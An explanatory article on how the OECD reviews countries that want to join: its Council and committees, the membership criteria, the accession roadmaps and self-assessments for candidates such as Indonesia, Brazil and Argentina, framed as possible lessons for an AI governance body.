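# How the OECD reviews countries that want to join, and what an AI governance body could take from it

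## What a country joins when it joins the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, based in Paris. Its staff collect comparable statistics and write policy analysis, and its member governments use it to work out common standards in fields such as tax, trade, corruption, education and the environment. Eighteen European states, the United States and Canada signed the founding treaty on 14 December 1960. The organisation began work in September 1961, replacing a Western European body whose main job had been to allocate American aid after the Second World War.

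Before a country can join the OECD, the existing members decide whether to consider it. Their criteria include like-mindedness, meaning that the country shares their stated commitment to democracy, the rule of law and open markets. Specialist committees then compare its laws and practices with OECD standards, one policy area at a time, and the members decide whether to admit it only after these reviews. The OECD (2024) put the number of committees at 26 when it launched the process with Thailand, and the OECD (2025) put it at 25 when Thailand submitted its first self-assessment in December 2025.

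People who design institutions for governing AI look at this procedure because expert committees screen a state's domestic rules before the state gets a vote. An AI governance body that admitted countries based on their national rules would need a way to check those rules, and the OECD has checked candidates in roughly this way since 2007.

### Council, Secretariat and committees

Article 1 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) gives the organisation the broad aim of promoting policies for economic growth, employment and rising living standards, for sound economic expansion in member and non-member countries, and for the growth of world trade. Members' day-to-day obligations to one another are mostly to share information and consult. Under Article 3, they keep each other informed, supply the organisation with the data it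 needs, consult continuously, and co-ordinate their actions "where appropriate".

The Council governs the OECD, and all the organisation's formal acts derive from it. Each member has one representative on the Council, as does the European Union, which is not a member. The Secretary-General, who heads the staff, normally chairs its meetings. Ministers meet as the Council once a year, and one or more member countries chair that meeting.

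The Secretariat is the OECD's permanent staff. By the OECD's count it has more than 3,500 people, including economists, lawyers, scientists and statisticians. Article 11 of the Convention forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government. That rule matters in an accession review because the Secretariat writes the report that a committee works from.

The substantive committees are standing groups of officials from member governments, each responsible for one policy area. The OECD explains that these areas largely match those of national ministries, so health officials go to the Health Committee and budget officials to the Committee of Senior Budget Officials. There are more than 300 such bodies, counting working parties and other subsidiary groups. Around 40,000 people attend their meetings each year, including some from universities, business and civil society.

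An accession review begins when the Council adopts an accession roadmap, which sets the terms, conditions and process for one candidate. Under the roadmap for Indonesia (OECD, 2024), the Secretariat gathers information and writes background reports. The committees discuss those reports with the candidate, recommend changes to its laws and policies, and each adopt a formal opinion, a concluding assessment addressed to the Council. No committee can admit a candidate, but any of them can hold one up by withholding its opinion, because the opinions go to the Council as a single package.

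### Binding and non-binding instruments

OECD standards are set out in legal instruments, some of which are not legally binding. The OECD has produced more than 500 of these instruments since 1961, including some no longer in force. The Investment Committee's work includes examples of all three main kinds.

A Decision binds every member except those that abstained when the Council adopted it. For example, the Decision on the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises obliges governments to maintain a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and handles complaints about how companies behave.

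A Recommendation is not binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment and are expected to do their best to carry it out. One Recommendation covers the restrictions that governments place on foreign investment for national security reasons. Its principles include non-discrimination, transparency and proportionality.

A Declaration is made by the governments that endorse it, and usually sets out general principles or long-term goals. The OECD now classes such texts as "Substantive Outcome Documents". One example is the Declaration on International Investment and Multinational Enterprises, which has the guidelines for companies as an annex. The guidelines are therefore voluntary, but governments' duty to run an office for them is binding.

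Countries also negotiate international agreements within the OECD, such as the convention against bribing foreign officials, which bind the states that become parties to them.

A non-binding OECD standard, which a member can neglect without legal consequence, may become a condition of entry for a candidate country. Indonesia, for example, has to assess itself against every instrument in force that applies to all members, including Recommendations and Declarations. Each committee then lists the legal changes and other reforms that Indonesia must adopt before the committee will finish its review. A candidate can ask for a reservation, but only if it is in line with the practice of existing members.

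### Peer review, consensus and unanimity

Much of the committees' ordinary work is peer review: officials from other states examine a government's policies and recommend changes, which no court or penalty enforces. In *Joint effort*, Monocle's profile of the organisation, Ángel Gurría, then Secretary-General, said the job was to "show you a mirror and ask you if you like what you see". He added that the OECD does not tell Turkey or Mexico what to do. The Council expects Indonesia to be like-minded, which includes being ready to accept peer review. An accession review uses the same committees and much the same method, but the country under review wants membership, which the reviewers' governments can refuse.

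The OECD's members reach agreement under two rules, which differ in how they treat a government that would rather not take a position. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes in *The OECD's Structure* that the Council decides by consensus, which in diplomatic usage means that a text passes if no member objects, even if some members do not speak in favour. The Convention's phrase, in Article 6, is "mutual agreement of all the Members". Each member has one vote, and an abstention does not block a Decision or Recommendation, but the text does not apply to the member that abstained.

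That kind of abstention would make no sense for admissions, since a country cannot be a member in relation to 37 governments but not the thirty-eighth. Article 16 therefore sets a stricter rule, under which an invitation to join must be unanimous and a member may abstain only if the Council has first agreed unanimously to allow abstention in that case. The new membership then applies to every member, including any that abstained.

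The OECD's *Resolution of the Council on the Opening of Accession Discussions with Thailand* (2024) requires consensus in the Council to adopt Thailand's roadmap and unanimity, years later, to invite Thailand to join. Under either rule, one government can block a candidate. Its objection need not be based on the committees' findings, because the Council also considers shared values and "any other relevant information" when it decides.

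### What a member takes on

Paragraph 8 of Indonesia's roadmap contains the obligations of membership. A new member must:

- accept the aims of the organisation, as they stand in Article 1 of the Convention and in a preparatory report of December 1960;
- accede to the Convention and carry out all the undertakings in it;
- accept the Convention's two supplementary protocols, one on the representation of what is now the European Union and the other on the organisation's legal capacity, privileges and immunities;
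- accept, with no exception, all the internal rules already in force on governance, members' financial contributions, the budget, staff, procedure, relations with non-members and classified information;
- accept the organisation's financial statements;
- accept its working methods;
- accept all substantive legal instruments in force on the day the Council decides to issue the invitation, subject to any agreed reservations or observations.

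The last item accounts for most of the work. The candidate records its acceptance, and any agreed reservations, in a closing declaration called the Final Statement. It must also conclude an agreement on the privileges and immunities of the OECD and its staff before the Council decides whether to invite it.

A new member gets no money in return. The Convention has no article on loans or development funds for members, and under Article 20 members pay the organisation's general expenses on a scale that the Council sets. Candidates pay as well. Indonesia, for example, pays for its own review, including OECD staff time. Membership brings no security guarantee, since the Convention has no mutual defence clause, and no court in which one member could sue another. The only tribunal in Indonesia's roadmap is the Administrative Tribunal, which deals with staff matters.

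The Convention also has no procedure for expelling a member that has abandoned the standards it accepted, though a member may leave on twelve months' notice. Existing members therefore have good reason to examine a country closely before it joins.

A country that joins the OECD gains a part in its decisions. Non-members can already do a good deal there. Thailand had adhered to a number of legal instruments before its candidacy, and the OECD's *Participation Plan* lists Argentina as a participant in the Trade Committee since 1996 and Brazil since 1997. As accession candidates, these countries may attend every substantive committee that is open to all members, but they are excluded from confidential sessions and have no part in decision-making. Membership removes both limits and adds a seat on the Council, which gives the country a say over who joins next.

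### Enlargement since the 1990s

Japan joined in 1964, and Finland, Australia and New Zealand followed over the next decade, bringing the membership to 24. The next to join were Mexico in 1994, the Czech Republic in 1995, and Hungary, Poland and South Korea in 1996, according to the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*. The Slovak Republic joined in 2000.

The OECD has used roadmaps in its accession procedure since 2007, when the Council opened discussions with Chile, Estonia, Israel, Russia and Slovenia. All but Russia became members in 2010. The Council halted Russia's process in March 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, and ended it on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began.

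Two smaller rounds followed. The Council opened discussions with Colombia and Latvia on 29 May 2013 and adopted their roadmaps that September and October. It opened discussions with Costa Rica and Lithuania on 9 April 2015 and adopted both roadmaps on 8 July. Latvia became a member on 1 July 2016 and Lithuania on 5 July 2018, each a little over three years after its discussions opened. Colombia took nearly seven years, joining on 28 April 2020, and Costa Rica just over six, joining on 25 May 2021. The OECD sets no deadline and attributes the pace to how quickly a candidate adapts to its standards. That cannot be the whole explanation for Colombia, which signed its accession agreement in May 2018 but became a member almost two years later.

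In May 2026 the OECD had 38 members and eight candidates. On 25 January 2022 the OECD (2022) announced discussions with six of the candidates: Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania. Each would receive a roadmap once it had confirmed its adherence to the organisation's values. Five had one by June of that year, and Argentina received its roadmap in March 2024. By then the Council had also opened discussions with Indonesia, the first candidate from Southeast Asia. Thailand followed.

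| Candidate | Council opened discussions | Council adopted roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru, Romania | 25 January 2022 | 10 June 2022 |
| Argentina | 25 January 2022 | 26 March 2024 |
| Indonesia | 20 February 2024 | 29 March 2024 |
| Thailand | 17 June 2024 | 10 July 2024 |

Thailand's accession roadmap dates from 10 July 2024, the date given in the announcement of the launch in Bangkok. The Trade Committee's participation plan gives the date as 17 June, but the roadmap cannot have existed by then. That day the Council adopted a resolution that opened discussions with Thailand and asked the Secretary-General to prepare a draft roadmap "as a next step". The resolution also gave the 2022 candidates priority in the order of committee reviews. Thailand submitted its self-assessment, which starts the technical phase, on 8 December 2025.

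## Choosing candidates and writing the roadmap

A country can ask in writing to join the OECD, or the Council can consider a country without a request. Only the Council can open accession discussions. It bases that decision on four broad criteria, a file of evidence from the Secretary-General and its members' political judgement, because the committees have not yet reviewed the country. If the Council opens discussions, it sets the terms in an accession roadmap.

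### The Noboru criteria

The OECD assesses candidates against four criteria: like-mindedness, significant player, mutual benefit and global considerations. The criteria date from 2004, when Ambassador Noboru of Japan led a review of the OECD's size and membership. The Council decided in 2006 to use them, and the OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017) confirmed them.

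Noboru used two criteria, like-mindedness and being a significant player, to define an individual country's eligibility. A significant player is a country that is important in the world economy or in its region. The mutual benefit criterion means that both the country and the existing members should gain from its entry. The global considerations criterion concerns the balance of the whole membership, including its spread across regions, so how well a country meets it depends partly on which countries are already members.

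Noboru's report also warns that, in practice, none of the criteria should become a tool to "negatively 'filter' candidates". A small economy, for example, is not ruled out for being small. Estonia, with about 1.3 million people, became a candidate in 2007 alongside Russia.

The warning keeps the OECD open to many kinds of country, but it also leaves members unable to decide between applicants on the criteria alone. In 2017 the members confirmed that the four criteria have no order of priority and apply simultaneously. One government can therefore back a country for its size while another opposes it for the sake of regional balance, and both are applying the criteria correctly.

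### The Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members

In 2016 ministers asked for a review of how large the OECD should become. A working group chaired by Michelle d'Auray, Canada's ambassador, met twelve times between November 2016 and May 2017. Six countries had requested membership in writing within the previous year, and the group wanted the Council to have the same kind of information about each applicant.

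Under the resulting OECD Framework, the Secretary-General compiles a file on the country's institutions, economy, existing ties with the OECD and commitment to its values. The file also covers the country's "state of readiness", which has eight characteristics.

| Characteristic | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Rules-based open market economy | Progress towards adhering to the investment Declaration and the anti-bribery convention; a completed investment policy review; adherence to the corporate governance principles |
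| Tax transparency and co-operation | Membership of the global forum on exchanging tax information and of the framework against profit shifting by multinationals |
| Stable and transparent financial system | Progress towards adhering to the two codes on freeing capital movements and cross-border services |
| Access to information | Adherence to the Recommendations on statistics and internet policy |
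| Ability to sustain the process | Agreement to provide adequate resources and co-ordination |
| Active participation in committees | Formal status in committees and a record of taking part |
| Comparable data and analysis | At least one completed peer review; data for at least one flagship publication |
| Regional or global role | Constructive membership of other international bodies; ability to support the OECD's work in them |

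Some of this evidence is much harder to produce than the rest. A country that adheres to the investment Declaration must accept 13 related acts, four of them binding, and undergo a full review of its investment policies. To join the anti-bribery convention, a country needs the consent of the working group that monitors the convention. The group can refuse a country with adequate laws because its entry would not be of "mutual interest" to existing members. To adhere to the internet policy Recommendation, a country only has to send a letter. Members usually have 15 days to object, and nobody reviews the country's internet laws.

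To assess the country's values, the Secretariat draws on published indices such as the World Justice Project's rule of law indicators and Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. Where it can, it compares the country's scores with the OECD average or range.

The readiness evidence has no pass mark and is only an indication. The Council decides on "Members' judgement", and it may also turn down accession discussions and offer the country some other form of co-operation. The Framework does not settle how many countries to take or in what order. The working group added up the members, the candidates and the countries that might apply, and got a possible membership of 50, which it called "neither a target nor a ceiling". It left the Council to decide the order case by case.

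The Council used a 2023 version of the Framework when it opened discussions with Indonesia. It applied the same four criteria, according to the OECD's roadmap for the country.

### Why the applicants waited until 2022

Argentina first expressed its wish to join in 2016, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina files memorandum, key step to formalise OECD sign-up*. Brazil made a formal request in May 2017, according to the Brazilian government's *Brazil's Candidacy for OECD Membership* (2019). Both had to wait until January 2022.

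Lack of preparation does not explain Brazil's wait. By March 2019, Brazil had adhered to 73 OECD legal instruments and was taking part in about 30 committees, working parties and programmes. *Acessão do Brasil à OCDE* (Jacinto, Ribeiro and Pineli, 2022), a paper for the Brazilian government's economic research institute, describes Brazil as the non-member most involved in the organisation's work.

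The obstacle was largely disagreement among the members over how many countries to take, in what order, and how to balance European candidates against others. The United States wanted a slower enlargement than many European governments did, and it changed its mind about who should go first. President Trump endorsed Brazil's bid in March 2019. In an August letter to the OECD that reached the press in October, his Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, supported only Argentina and Romania. In January 2020 the administration put Brazil ahead of Argentina, where a left-wing government had taken office the month before.

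American support alone could not have been enough, because every other member also had a veto. Oxford Analytica's *Brazil's OECD accession will face delays* predicted that Brazil's displays of ideological closeness to the US government would not speed up its accession.

Brazil also created problems for itself. In 2020 its former justice minister, Sergio Moro, alleged that President Jair Bolsonaro had tried to interfere with the federal police. Drago Kos, who chaired the OECD's anti-bribery group, urged Brazilian officials to investigate. The Buenos Aires Times' *OECD opens accession talks with Argentina, Brazil and Peru* quotes him as wanting to be "absolutely sure that Brazil is not going backward".

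The Council eventually opened discussions with six applicants on the same day, three Latin American and three European, so the members no longer had to rank them or favour one region. The argument about regional balance continued. In *Case for Argentina OECD Accession*, Blejer (2024) argued for admitting Argentina without delay, partly because it would diversify a mostly European membership. This argument rests on global considerations and would not have helped Croatia, a European applicant.

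### What Indonesia's roadmap contains

The OECD's roadmap for Indonesia has 52 numbered paragraphs and an appendix of Core Principles for the committees.

The roadmap begins with shared values, taken mainly from a statement that ministers adopted in 2021 for the organisation's 60th anniversary. Indonesia has to demonstrate these values in its statements and actions, and members may take account of how it behaves in other international bodies. Bilateral disputes "should not be an impediment". This clause is clearly relevant to Indonesia, which had no diplomatic relations with Israel, an OECD member, when the Council adopted the roadmap. The Council handles the question of values itself, reviewing it regularly, and can call Indonesia's representatives to a special meeting if it has concerns. The committees' formal opinions cover laws, policies and practices.

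Seven policy areas follow: structural reform, open trade and investment, inclusive growth, governance, the environment, digitalisation and infrastructure. Some entries are broad, such as strengthening public governance and the fight against corruption. Others include positions on current disputes, such as the trade entry's opposition to economic coercion and support for a trading system centred on the World Trade Organization. The list is not exhaustive, so a committee can raise other matters.

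The roadmap then names the 26 reviewing committees. This table groups them for convenience, and the last column shows which ones did not take part in the review of Chile that began in 2007.

| Field | Committees reviewing Indonesia | Not on Chile's list |
|---|---|---|
| Business, finance and tax | Investment; Bribery; Corporate Governance; Financial Markets; Insurance and Private Pensions; Competition; Fiscal Affairs; Consumer Policy | None |
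| Government and the economy | Public Governance; Senior Budget Officials; Regulatory Policy; Regional Development; Statistics; Economic and Development Review | Senior Budget Officials; Regulatory Policy; Regional Development |
| Environment | Environment Policy; Chemicals and Biotechnology | None |
| Social policy | Education; Employment, Labour and Social Affairs; Health | Education; Health |
| Trade and particular industries | Trade; Agriculture; Fisheries; Steel; Shipbuilding | Shipbuilding |
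| Science and technology | Scientific and Technological Policy; Digital Policy (which also deals with AI) | None |

The Secretary-General assesses any legal instrument that none of these committees covers, and reports on it to the Council.

Argentina's roadmap also lists 26 committees, but when Argentina submitted its self-assessment in November 2025, the OECD announced that 25 expert committees would take part. It did not explain the difference, but the likely reason is a merger. The Committee on Financial Markets took over the activities of the Insurance and Private Pensions Committee in November 2024 (Bulgarian Ministry of Finance, *The Committee on Financial Markets*), and the OECD (2026) lists insurance and pensions as a working party of that committee.

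The count for Indonesia fell in the same way. The OECD's *Ministers welcome roadmap for accession discussions with Indonesia* gave it as 26, but Antara News' *Indonesia's OECD accession to enter technical review in July* reports that Secretary-General Mathias Cormann later gave it as 25. So Argentina does not seem to have won an exemption. A different committee presumably still reviews insurance and pensions.

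### The two tests

Paragraph 14 of the OECD's roadmap for Indonesia contains the two tests that every committee applies. Each committee evaluates:

- "the willingness and ability of Indonesia to implement" the OECD legal instruments in the committee's field;
- Indonesia's policies and practices as compared with OECD best policies and practices, with reference to the Core Principles.

To test whether Indonesia is willing and able to comply, the OECD starts from texts that Indonesia can read in advance. Indonesia proposes changes, and a schedule for making them, wherever it falls short of one of these texts. A government may be willing to comply but unable to. It may, for example, have passed a law against foreign bribery but have no investigators free to enforce it. A committee therefore has to look at institutions as well as laws.

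The comparison with best practice gives a committee more discretion. The roadmap does not define best practice or give a formula for measuring how far a country is from it. The Core Principles narrow the question, some much more than others. Those for the anti-bribery group include some points that a lawyer could check in a country's statutes, such as whether bribing a foreign official is a crime and whether bribes are tax-deductible. The Committee on Financial Markets, however, has to judge whether the financial system is "market-oriented and sufficiently open, efficient and sound", and reasonable officials could disagree about that even with the same evidence.

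The lists of Core Principles are also not exhaustive, and a committee may consider Indonesia's position on rules made outside the OECD, such as major multilateral agreements. So a candidate could accept every OECD instrument and still fail to satisfy a committee. Members benefit because they can examine fields in which the OECD has written few rules, and look at what a government does as well as what it has signed.

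### Confidentiality and changes to the terms

Discussions with Indonesia are confidential in principle, so officials can speak frankly. The Secretary-General may publish the Secretariat's background reports before the process ends, but the published versions should leave out the final evaluation on the two tests, which is for the Council only. An outsider may therefore learn a lot about Indonesia's pension rules or fisheries, but not whether the committee thought they were good enough.

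The terms can change during the review. Paragraph 2 lets the Council amend the roadmap "in response to changing circumstances" and does not require Indonesia's agreement. Even without an amendment, Indonesia must assess itself against any legal instrument that the OECD adopts or revises after Indonesia has submitted its self-assessment. A slow candidate may therefore face more requirements at the end than it did at the start. This rule is meant to keep a country from joining on standards that are several years old and beginning its membership behind the other members.

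### Who pays

The OECD charges Indonesia for the staff time spent on its review, and also for missions, meetings, documents, translation and including it in the organisation's work while it is a candidate. The charges cover the period from the Council's decision to open discussions, including the weeks before the roadmap was adopted.

Indonesia pays in advance, based on an annual estimate that includes a margin for unforeseen costs. Unspent money carries over to the next year, and the two sides settle the balance at the end. The roadmap gives no total, because the cost depends partly on how fast Indonesia supplies information and responds to recommendations.

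Chile's roadmap estimated the cost of the accession process at €4.14 million for 2007 to 2009, of which Chile had to pay €1.96 million before 1 January 2008 (OECD, 2007). The final amount would depend on how fast the process went, how efficiently Chile provided information and what position it took on the obligations of membership. A candidate that contests many points therefore pays for the extra time its objections take.

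This arrangement spares existing members most of the expense of enlargement and gives the candidate a reason to avoid delays. But the candidate also pays for the staff who write the reports on it. The risk to their independence is limited because officials from member governments adopt the opinions, and the candidate has no vote on them.

### From Chile's terms to Indonesia's

The OECD already had a common template in 2007. The Council agreed a general procedure for accessions that May, and the OECD's roadmaps for Israel and Chile open with the same text. By 2024 the conditions had become stricter, but the outline was broadly the same, with values first, then committee reviews and finally a unanimous decision.

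Under the OECD's 2007 terms, Chile could accept a substantive legal instrument, reject it, accept it with reservations or other declarations, or accept it with a timetable for carrying it out. The Council expected candidates to reject instruments or enter reservations sparingly, and warned that either could affect its decision. Indonesia's roadmap omits the option to reject and has a stricter rule on reservations.

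The timing of reforms also changed. Chile could accept many instruments before its laws complied with them, as long as it undertook to change those laws within a reasonable period. Before its accession process ends, Indonesia must adopt every reform that a committee considers essential. Committees can still ask for reports after a country joins, but these cover further steps and how the reforms are working.

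In 2007 the OECD also divided its committees by type of review. Twelve examined Chile's position on legal instruments and the adequacy of its policies, "taking into account its economic and social situation". Five, in fields with few or no instruments, judged how well Chile's policies fitted with those of members. Three, for fisheries, steel and agriculture, only had to consider and discuss its policies. The OECD's chronology confirms the total of 20. All 26 committees on Indonesia's list apply both tests in paragraph 14, which makes no allowance for Indonesia's economic and social situation.

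The environmental terms grew the most. Chile's three core principles on environment policy all concerned waste: producing less and treating it safely, exporting less for final disposal, and allowing trade in waste for recovery. The committee also looked at Chile's wider environmental policy and its position on international agreements, but the principles did not cover greenhouse gases or forests.

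By June 2022 the Council had made both a priority. In its roadmap for Peru, the OECD (2022) included reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 and halting and reversing deforestation as agreed at the 2021 Glasgow climate conference. It also asked for "effective actions to translate this on the ground". The roadmaps for Argentina and Indonesia have the same passage. Indonesia's Core Principles add respect for the rights of indigenous peoples, "no backsliding" in climate ambition, and a 2030 deadline for halting and reversing deforestation.

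Smaller changes follow the same pattern. Chile needed a credible plan for a National Contact Point, the office that handles complaints about multinational companies, while Indonesia needs a working office with adequate resources. On bribery, the newer list adds liability for companies, freedom from undue influence for prosecutors and courts, and protection for whistleblowers.

Brazil's roadmap dates from the same day as Peru's. Jacinto and colleagues describe the same sequence for Brazil, with a self-assessment followed by committee reviews. The committees compare Brazil's policies with best practice and consider whether it is able and committed to carry out reforms. Peru's list has 24 reviewing committees and omits Steel and Shipbuilding, while the Brazilian government's *Brazil advances in access to the OECD* counts 26 committees and working groups for Brazil.

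The OECD (2024) adopted Argentina's roadmap three days before Indonesia's, and the two are almost identical. The main difference is that Argentina, like the other 2022 candidates, first had to confirm in writing that it adhered to the 2021 statements of values.

The Council skipped this step for Indonesia and asked for the country's draft roadmap in the same decision that opened discussions. Indonesia still has to show its adherence in practice, however.

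The Council can hold a government to a written confirmation, but a government can provide one with little effort. In the Brazilian government's *Letter from the President of the Federative Republic of Brazil* (2022), Bolsonaro replied on the day of the Council's decision that Brazil was ready to begin, "without any hesitation". When the roadmap appeared that June, Brandão (2022), in *Brazil Accession to the OECD*, described a country whose policies on the environment, corruption and human rights were being dismantled. If that description was right, the members could learn little from the letter about what Brazil was doing and would need the reviews to find out.

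### A common template or terms fitted to each country

With a common template, the 25 committees reviewing eight countries can use the same lists for each, and a new candidate can study what the OECD asked of the last one. The template also makes it harder for a candidate to complain of unequal treatment, or to bargain for easier terms because a neighbour received them.

Common wording is useful on sensitive subjects too. When the OECD (2022) announced the six candidates, it asked all of them to adhere to statements that included a commitment to halt and reverse deforestation. This demands far more of Brazil than of Croatia, but Brazil could not say that the OECD had written it for Brazil alone. The human rights federation FIDH and its partners, in *OECD's accession roadmap may push Brazil to enact crucial reforms* (2022), welcomed the roadmap's terms on the environment, human rights defenders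 and indigenous peoples, provided that the OECD and Brazil implemented them properly.

The argument for tailoring terms to each country is that countries start from different places. Jacinto and colleagues found that Brazil had adhered to 44% of the OECD's legal instruments by June 2022. Its adherence was high in agriculture and anti-corruption but low in the environment, energy and employment. A roadmap written for Brazil could have focused on the gaps and set a date for closing each one. Brandão thought the Council missed a chance to involve civil society in designing the roadmap. Domestic groups could have helped to identify those gaps.

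In practice the OECD fits its terms to each country, but mostly after adopting the roadmap. The Council makes small adjustments to the list of committees, but the real conditions of entry are the lists of required reforms that the committees draw up in confidential discussions. A government therefore accepts the roadmap, and starts paying, before it knows what the committees will require. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether two candidates with the same problem received the same demand. Publishing the lists would largely solve this without changing the common template, though governments might then speak less frankly about their failings.

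## The candidate's self-assessment

A candidate's first large task under its roadmap is to write the Initial Memorandum, in which the government compares its laws, policies and practices with each of the OECD's legal instruments. Each committee starts its technical review from the part that covers its field. The OECD (2025) called Indonesia's memorandum a "preliminary self-assessment", and a committee can disagree with any of it.

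### Who writes it

Under the OECD's roadmap, Indonesia should keep a senior official in the capital to coordinate the ministries and post another in Paris to handle practical matters. It should also give the Secretariat a list of contacts for the committee reviews. Everything it sends must be in English or French.

Someone then has to allocate the instruments to ministries and agencies, and governments have put different offices in charge of this. Argentina's foreign ministry coordinated the drafting, while Brazil gave the job to Casa Civil, the office of the president's chief of staff, which can probably press a slow ministry harder than a foreign ministry can.

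Brazil's self-assessment involved 972 federal officials from 26 ministries and 48 affiliated bodies, according to Casa Civil's *O Memorando em Números* (2022). Brazil held 120 workshops in which officials compared the country's policies with the OECD texts, and the work produced 1,170 pages in 32 chapters. The government sent the result with a letter dated 30 September 2022, according to Máximo's *Brazil files initial memorandum, moves one step closer to joining OECD* (2022). That was less than four months after the OECD Council adopted the roadmap, but Brazil had set up a council and a managing committee for its OECD bid in 2019.

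Other candidates took longer than they had planned. In May 2024 Indonesia expected to finish its memorandum within 250 days, or by early 2025, according to Asia News Network's *President Jokowi, Economic Minister affirms Indonesia's commitment to OECD accession*. It submitted the memorandum on 3 June 2025. Argentina first promised its memorandum by the end of 2024, the Buenos Aires Times reports, and delivered it on 11 November 2025.

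### Positions, action plans and reservations

For each instrument, the responsible ministry has to say how far the country complies. This includes instruments the country already adheres to, because a government can adhere to a text without carrying it out.

Where Indonesia falls short, its proposed changes and their dates go into an action plan. The Council regularly discusses the candidate's progress, and its members can hold the government to the dates it has named.

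Indonesia can also ask for a reservation, which exempts a country from part of an instrument, or for an observation, which usually explains how the country understands or applies it. Either must be in line with members' practice. Under the OECD's Core Principles on investment, for example, limits on foreign ownership must be few and must concern sectors where such limits "are not uncommon in OECD countries". Many members cap foreign ownership of airlines, so a candidate with a similar cap has a good case. It would have a much weaker case for a cap on foreign-owned supermarkets. Reservations to the two codes on capital movements and services can cover only existing restrictions, so a candidate cannot invent a new one to bargain away later.

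The memorandum only proposes reservations, and the Final Statement records the ones that the OECD agrees to.

### An example: Brazil's transfer pricing rules

When two companies in the same multinational group trade across a border, the price they set, called a transfer price, determines which country can tax the profit. In a Recommendation, the OECD asks tax authorities to follow the arm's-length principle, which means taxing the companies as if they had charged what unrelated companies would have charged.

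Brazil's old rules relied heavily on fixed profit margins instead. Suppose a Brazilian company buys a machine from its foreign parent for 95 and resells it for 100. If independent distributors also earn 5 on such a sale, 95 is an arm's-length price. With a fixed margin of 20%, however, Brazil would accept a cost of only 80 and tax a profit of 20. The parent's country would still tax the parent on a sale at 95, so both countries would tax the same 15.

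An OECD study group concluded that Brazil's transfer pricing rules were inconsistent with the arm's-length principle and had to change, according to International Tax Review's *The impact of OECD membership on TP in Brazil*. The table uses invented wording to show how a government could turn that finding into an entry in its memorandum.

| Part of the entry | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Instrument | Recommendation on transfer pricing between associated enterprises |
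| Present law | The tax code sets fixed margins for trade between related companies |
| Position | We accept the Recommendation but do not yet comply; we request no reservation |
| Action plan | Replace the fixed margins with the arm's-length principle; train tax auditors to apply it |
| Schedule | Bill to Congress within six months; new rules optional in the first year and compulsory from the second |

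A reservation would have been hard to defend, because OECD members themselves follow the arm's-length principle. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed Brazil's new transfer pricing rules into law in June 2023. They were optional for companies in 2023 and compulsory from 2024, according to Mondaq's *Brazil Senate endorses OECD transfer pricing guidelines*.

Brazil has a new law but may not be able to apply it. A tax auditor can check a fixed margin with a calculator, but to apply the arm's-length principle, the auditor has to find comparable sales between independent companies and argue about how comparable they are.

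### Submission and later changes

Indonesia had to show its draft to the Secretariat and make any appropriate changes before formally submitting the memorandum. Brazil went through the same step. Correio Braziliense (2023) reports that Brazil's managing committee approved the text after a revision that the Secretariat had called for. The roadmap sets no standard for the draft at this stage and describes the check as part of the Secretariat's help to the candidate.

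If the OECD adopts or revises an instrument after Indonesia has submitted its self-assessment, Indonesia submits an additional one covering the change, and the relevant committee evaluates it. If that committee has already adopted its formal opinion, the Secretariat may evaluate the addition instead, so that the committee doesn't have to reopen its review. Once the Council has invited Indonesia to join, the OECD expects it to adhere to new instruments as a member would.

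### Why the number of instruments varies

Costa Rica had to take a position on 260 instruments in 2015, according to The Tico Times' *OECD lays down Costa Rica's 'roadmap' to membership*. Indonesia's 2025 memorandum covers 240 instruments in 26 policy areas. Sources give several totals for Brazil alone: 246 in January 2022 in the Brazilian government's *Brazil's path to become a full member of the OECD* (2022), 257 that June in Mercado&Consumo's *Brasil já aderiu a 112 dos 257 instrumentos para entrar na OCDE*, and 230 in Brazil's memorandum.

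The counts differ partly because the OECD adds and repeals instruments over time, and partly because people count different things. The OECD's *Annual Update on OECD Standard Setting* refers to an evaluation against "all OECD legal instruments", but Indonesia's roadmap covers only those in force that apply to all members. A count that includes instruments binding only some members will be higher. A change in what was counted probably explains most of the drop in Brazil's total, because 27 is a lot of instruments to repeal in three months. Casa Civil describes the 230 as the instruments the OECD had specified.

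The choice of list also affects how well a country appears to be doing. In June 2022 Brazil adhered to 112 of 257 instruments, or 44%. In September it adhered to 108 of 230, or 47%, so its share had risen even though the number had fallen.

The OECD's own counts of the legal instruments Argentina adheres to vary. The OECD's *Ministers welcome adoption of roadmap for accession discussions with Argentina* (2024) counted 58. When the Secretary-General received the memorandum in Buenos Aires in November 2025, he put the number at 57 in his speech, while the OECD's announcement of the event referred to "more than 60" standards. "Standards" may be a looser term than "legal instruments".

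Casa Civil's chart divides the 230 instruments Brazil has to assess itself against into binding and non-binding ones. Almost certainly, 208 are non-binding, so about nine-tenths of the memorandum concerns texts that impose no legal duty on existing members. Máximo writes that 208 of the instruments are indispensable for entry, but this looks like a misreading of the chart.

Of the 230 instruments, Brazil adhered to 108, had asked to adhere to 45 and had not adhered to 77. These totals don't measure compliance, because Brazilian law may match some of the 77 and may not match some of the 108.

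### Where the candidates stood in late 2026

| Candidate | Memorandum | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30 September 2022 | In technical review, with no target date |
| Indonesia | 3 June 2025 | In technical review, which the government hopes to finish in 2029 or 2030 |
| Argentina | 11 November 2025 | In the technical phase, with 25 committees |
| Thailand | 8 December 2025 | In technical review; the government wants to join within two years |

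Brazil was the first of these four to submit, but accession lost priority after the 2022 election, according to Correio Braziliense. The new government set up an interministerial working group on the OECD in 2023. The International Energy Agency began Brazil's accession in February 2026, according to the Brazilian government's *Start of Brazil's accession process to the International Energy Agency* (2026). The agency is an optional OECD body with its own membership procedure, and joining it would not make Brazil a member of the OECD.

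Peru, whose roadmap is as old as Brazil's, was still a candidate in May 2026.

By June 2026 Indonesia had received 20 questionnaires from the OECD and had been through fact-finding missions on the environment and public governance, according to the news agency ANTARA. It had also made its first appearance before a committee, where it presented its environmental policies.

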